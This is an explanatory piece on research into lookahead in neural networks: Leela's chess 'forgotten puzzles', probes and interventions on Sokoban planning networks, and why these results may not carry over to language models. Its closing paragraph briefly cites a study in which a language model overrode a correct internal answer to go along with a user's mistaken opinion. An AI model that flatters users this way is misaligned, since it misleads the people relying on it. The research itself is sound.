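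The control cuts answer this objection for part of the set. If every middle-layer answer were a lucky guess, cutting the entry that links the third move to the first should have no more effect than cutting the others. But the test covered fewer than a quarter of the forgotten puzzles, and in more than half of those tested, the right move stayed in first place even with two lookahead entries cut. The researchers point out that information can travel by other routes, so these figures are minimums. The network does sometimes find a move by looking ahead and then play another, but the number of the 8,648 puzzles in which this happened is uncertain.

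The answers could also be artifacts of the reading method, because the part of the network that scores moves normally receives finished activations. Three findings make this unlikely to be the whole explanation. Moves from later layers were stronger, as expected if the method reads something real. Changing how the method treats some constant terms altered the share of puzzles solved at any layer by at most 2.7 percentage points and left the set of forgotten puzzles almost the same. Other Leela networks also had forgotten puzzles. The patching tests measured changes in the network's ordinary output, so they depend on the reading method only for the choice of puzzles.

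Leela's estimate of its winning chances, which comes from the same layers as the move, is harder to reconcile with the claim that it had solved the puzzle internally. In forgotten puzzles, it put the average probability of a win at 21.6% before the right move and 75.6% after it. If the network had fully worked out the winning line, the first figure should have been higher. Sandmann and colleagues reply that the estimate agrees with the moves the network tends to choose, since a player who will probably miss a win is less likely to win. The two outputs are therefore consistent, but both are wrong by the standard of the training games, in which a search chose the moves. The lookahead may have supplied enough information to favor the right move without establishing that it won.

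A test that scored only the moves played would give the network zero on all 8,648 puzzles, even those where its lookahead had found the answer.

### Plans in Sokoban networks

Leela chooses each move in a separate forward pass, but a network that plays Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, can carry a plan from one move to the next. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained such a network at DeepMind. They rewarded it for solving levels with four boxes and gave it no rules of the game and no search program. The network has three layers, runs them three times before each move, and keeps its activations for the next move.

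Guez and colleagues judged planning from behavior, testing whether the network could handle new levels, learn from relatively few examples and benefit from extra thinking time. It solved 99% of new levels from the easiest set, compared with 96% for a large network without memory. But good rules of thumb might also have produced these results, so later researchers examined the network's internal workings.

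Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict whether the network would later push a box off each square of the board, and in which direction. Each probe read only the activations for one square. Probes given the board instead of these activations did much worse, so the network had computed something that probes couldn't readily extract from the board alone.

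When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. These paths changed as the network kept computing. In one level, they first followed an obvious route, then switched to a longer one because the obvious route was blocked. The researchers could also change the network's behavior by changing its representation of the plan.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues tested similar probes on hard levels. Their probe for box movements predicted moves 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. They then altered the network's activations to change a probe's prediction and checked whether the network's moves matched the new prediction.

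| What the probe predicts | Accuracy (F1) | Interventions that changed behavior as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move | 0.86 | 49.3% |
| Direction in which the player will move | 0.72 | 7.1% |
| Next box the player will move | 0.74 | 5.5% |
| Next target the player will fill | 0.54 | 4.6% |

The network seems to plan mainly in terms of where boxes will go. Its next box was fairly easy to read from the activations, but changing that information had little effect. Many of the failed interventions on box directions would have pushed a box somewhere useless. The success rate rose from 49.3% to 82.5% when the researchers counted an intervention as successful if it could redirect the box in at least one of the three other directions without an obvious dead end.

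### Levels that need more thinking time

Taufeeque and colleagues also gave the network extra thinking steps, in which it received the opening position again without being able to move. Six of these steps raised its success rate by 4.7%. The plan that the probe read from the activations became longer and more accurate during these steps.

The network solved some levels only when it had extra time. Without that time, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early in those levels, and a premature push in Sokoban can make a level impossible to solve. The network had the same parameters and planning mechanism in both conditions, so its failures without the extra time were a clear case of limited computation masking competence.

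The network also gave itself more time to plan. Near the start of a level, the player sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, even though every step carried a small penalty. The plan was usually worse at the start of these circles than at the same point in other levels, and it improved faster while the player circled. Giving the network six thinking steps at the start of the level eliminated about 75% of the early circles. When the researchers trained new versions of the network that could wait for a smaller penalty than moving, waiting replaced many of the circles. A tester who scored the number of steps would count the circling as bad planning, although it helped the network plan.

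Researchers disagree about how the network arrives at its plan. Bush and colleagues think the process resembles a search that works forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. Taufeeque and colleagues found one plan that the network kept improving, but no sign that it assigned values to competing plans and chose the best. They report low confidence in this negative result because the network may compare plans in a way they did not test. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) later identified groups of activations that directly represent the tendency to move in each direction, either soon or later in the level. Whether or not the process counts as search, it meets the definition of lookahead, because the pushes planned for later affect the present move.

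### Why the results do not carry over to language models

These networks show that training can produce lookahead without anyone programming it, and that a network with working lookahead can still choose the wrong move. Language models may not do the same, because their training is very different. Leela learned to match the results of a search, and the Sokoban network learned from levels that one bad push could make unsolvable. Language models spend most of their training predicting the next token of existing text, which often requires no lookahead. Jenner and colleagues warn that chess may favor lookahead more than most tasks do.

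The methods are also hard to transfer to language models. In Leela and the Sokoban networks, researchers could look for a future move on the square where it would happen. Text has no equivalent place for the fourth step of a plan the model has not yet written, and there is usually no single right continuation to search for. Even a language model that plays chess from a list of moves must first infer where the pieces are, whereas Leela receives the board as its input.

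Leela and language models also differ in how extra computation can correct a mistake. Leela's search examines the position after the neglected move, finds that the position is winning, and plays the move. A language model that reasons in writing might recover in a similar way, but only if it writes down the right step. Sandmann and colleagues suggest, as an untested interpretation, that a preference like Leela's could be harder to remove from a reasoning model, because training can reward a correct line of reasoning only if the model sometimes produces one.

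Two studies of language models offer the closest parallels. Halawi and colleagues found that when a prompt contained false examples, a model's middle layers could contain the right answer even though later layers replaced it with a wrong one. Wang and colleagues found a similar override when a model went along with a user's mistaken opinion. Both cases resemble the puzzles in which Leela found the right move but played another, but neither involved a model that had worked out the later steps of a plan.
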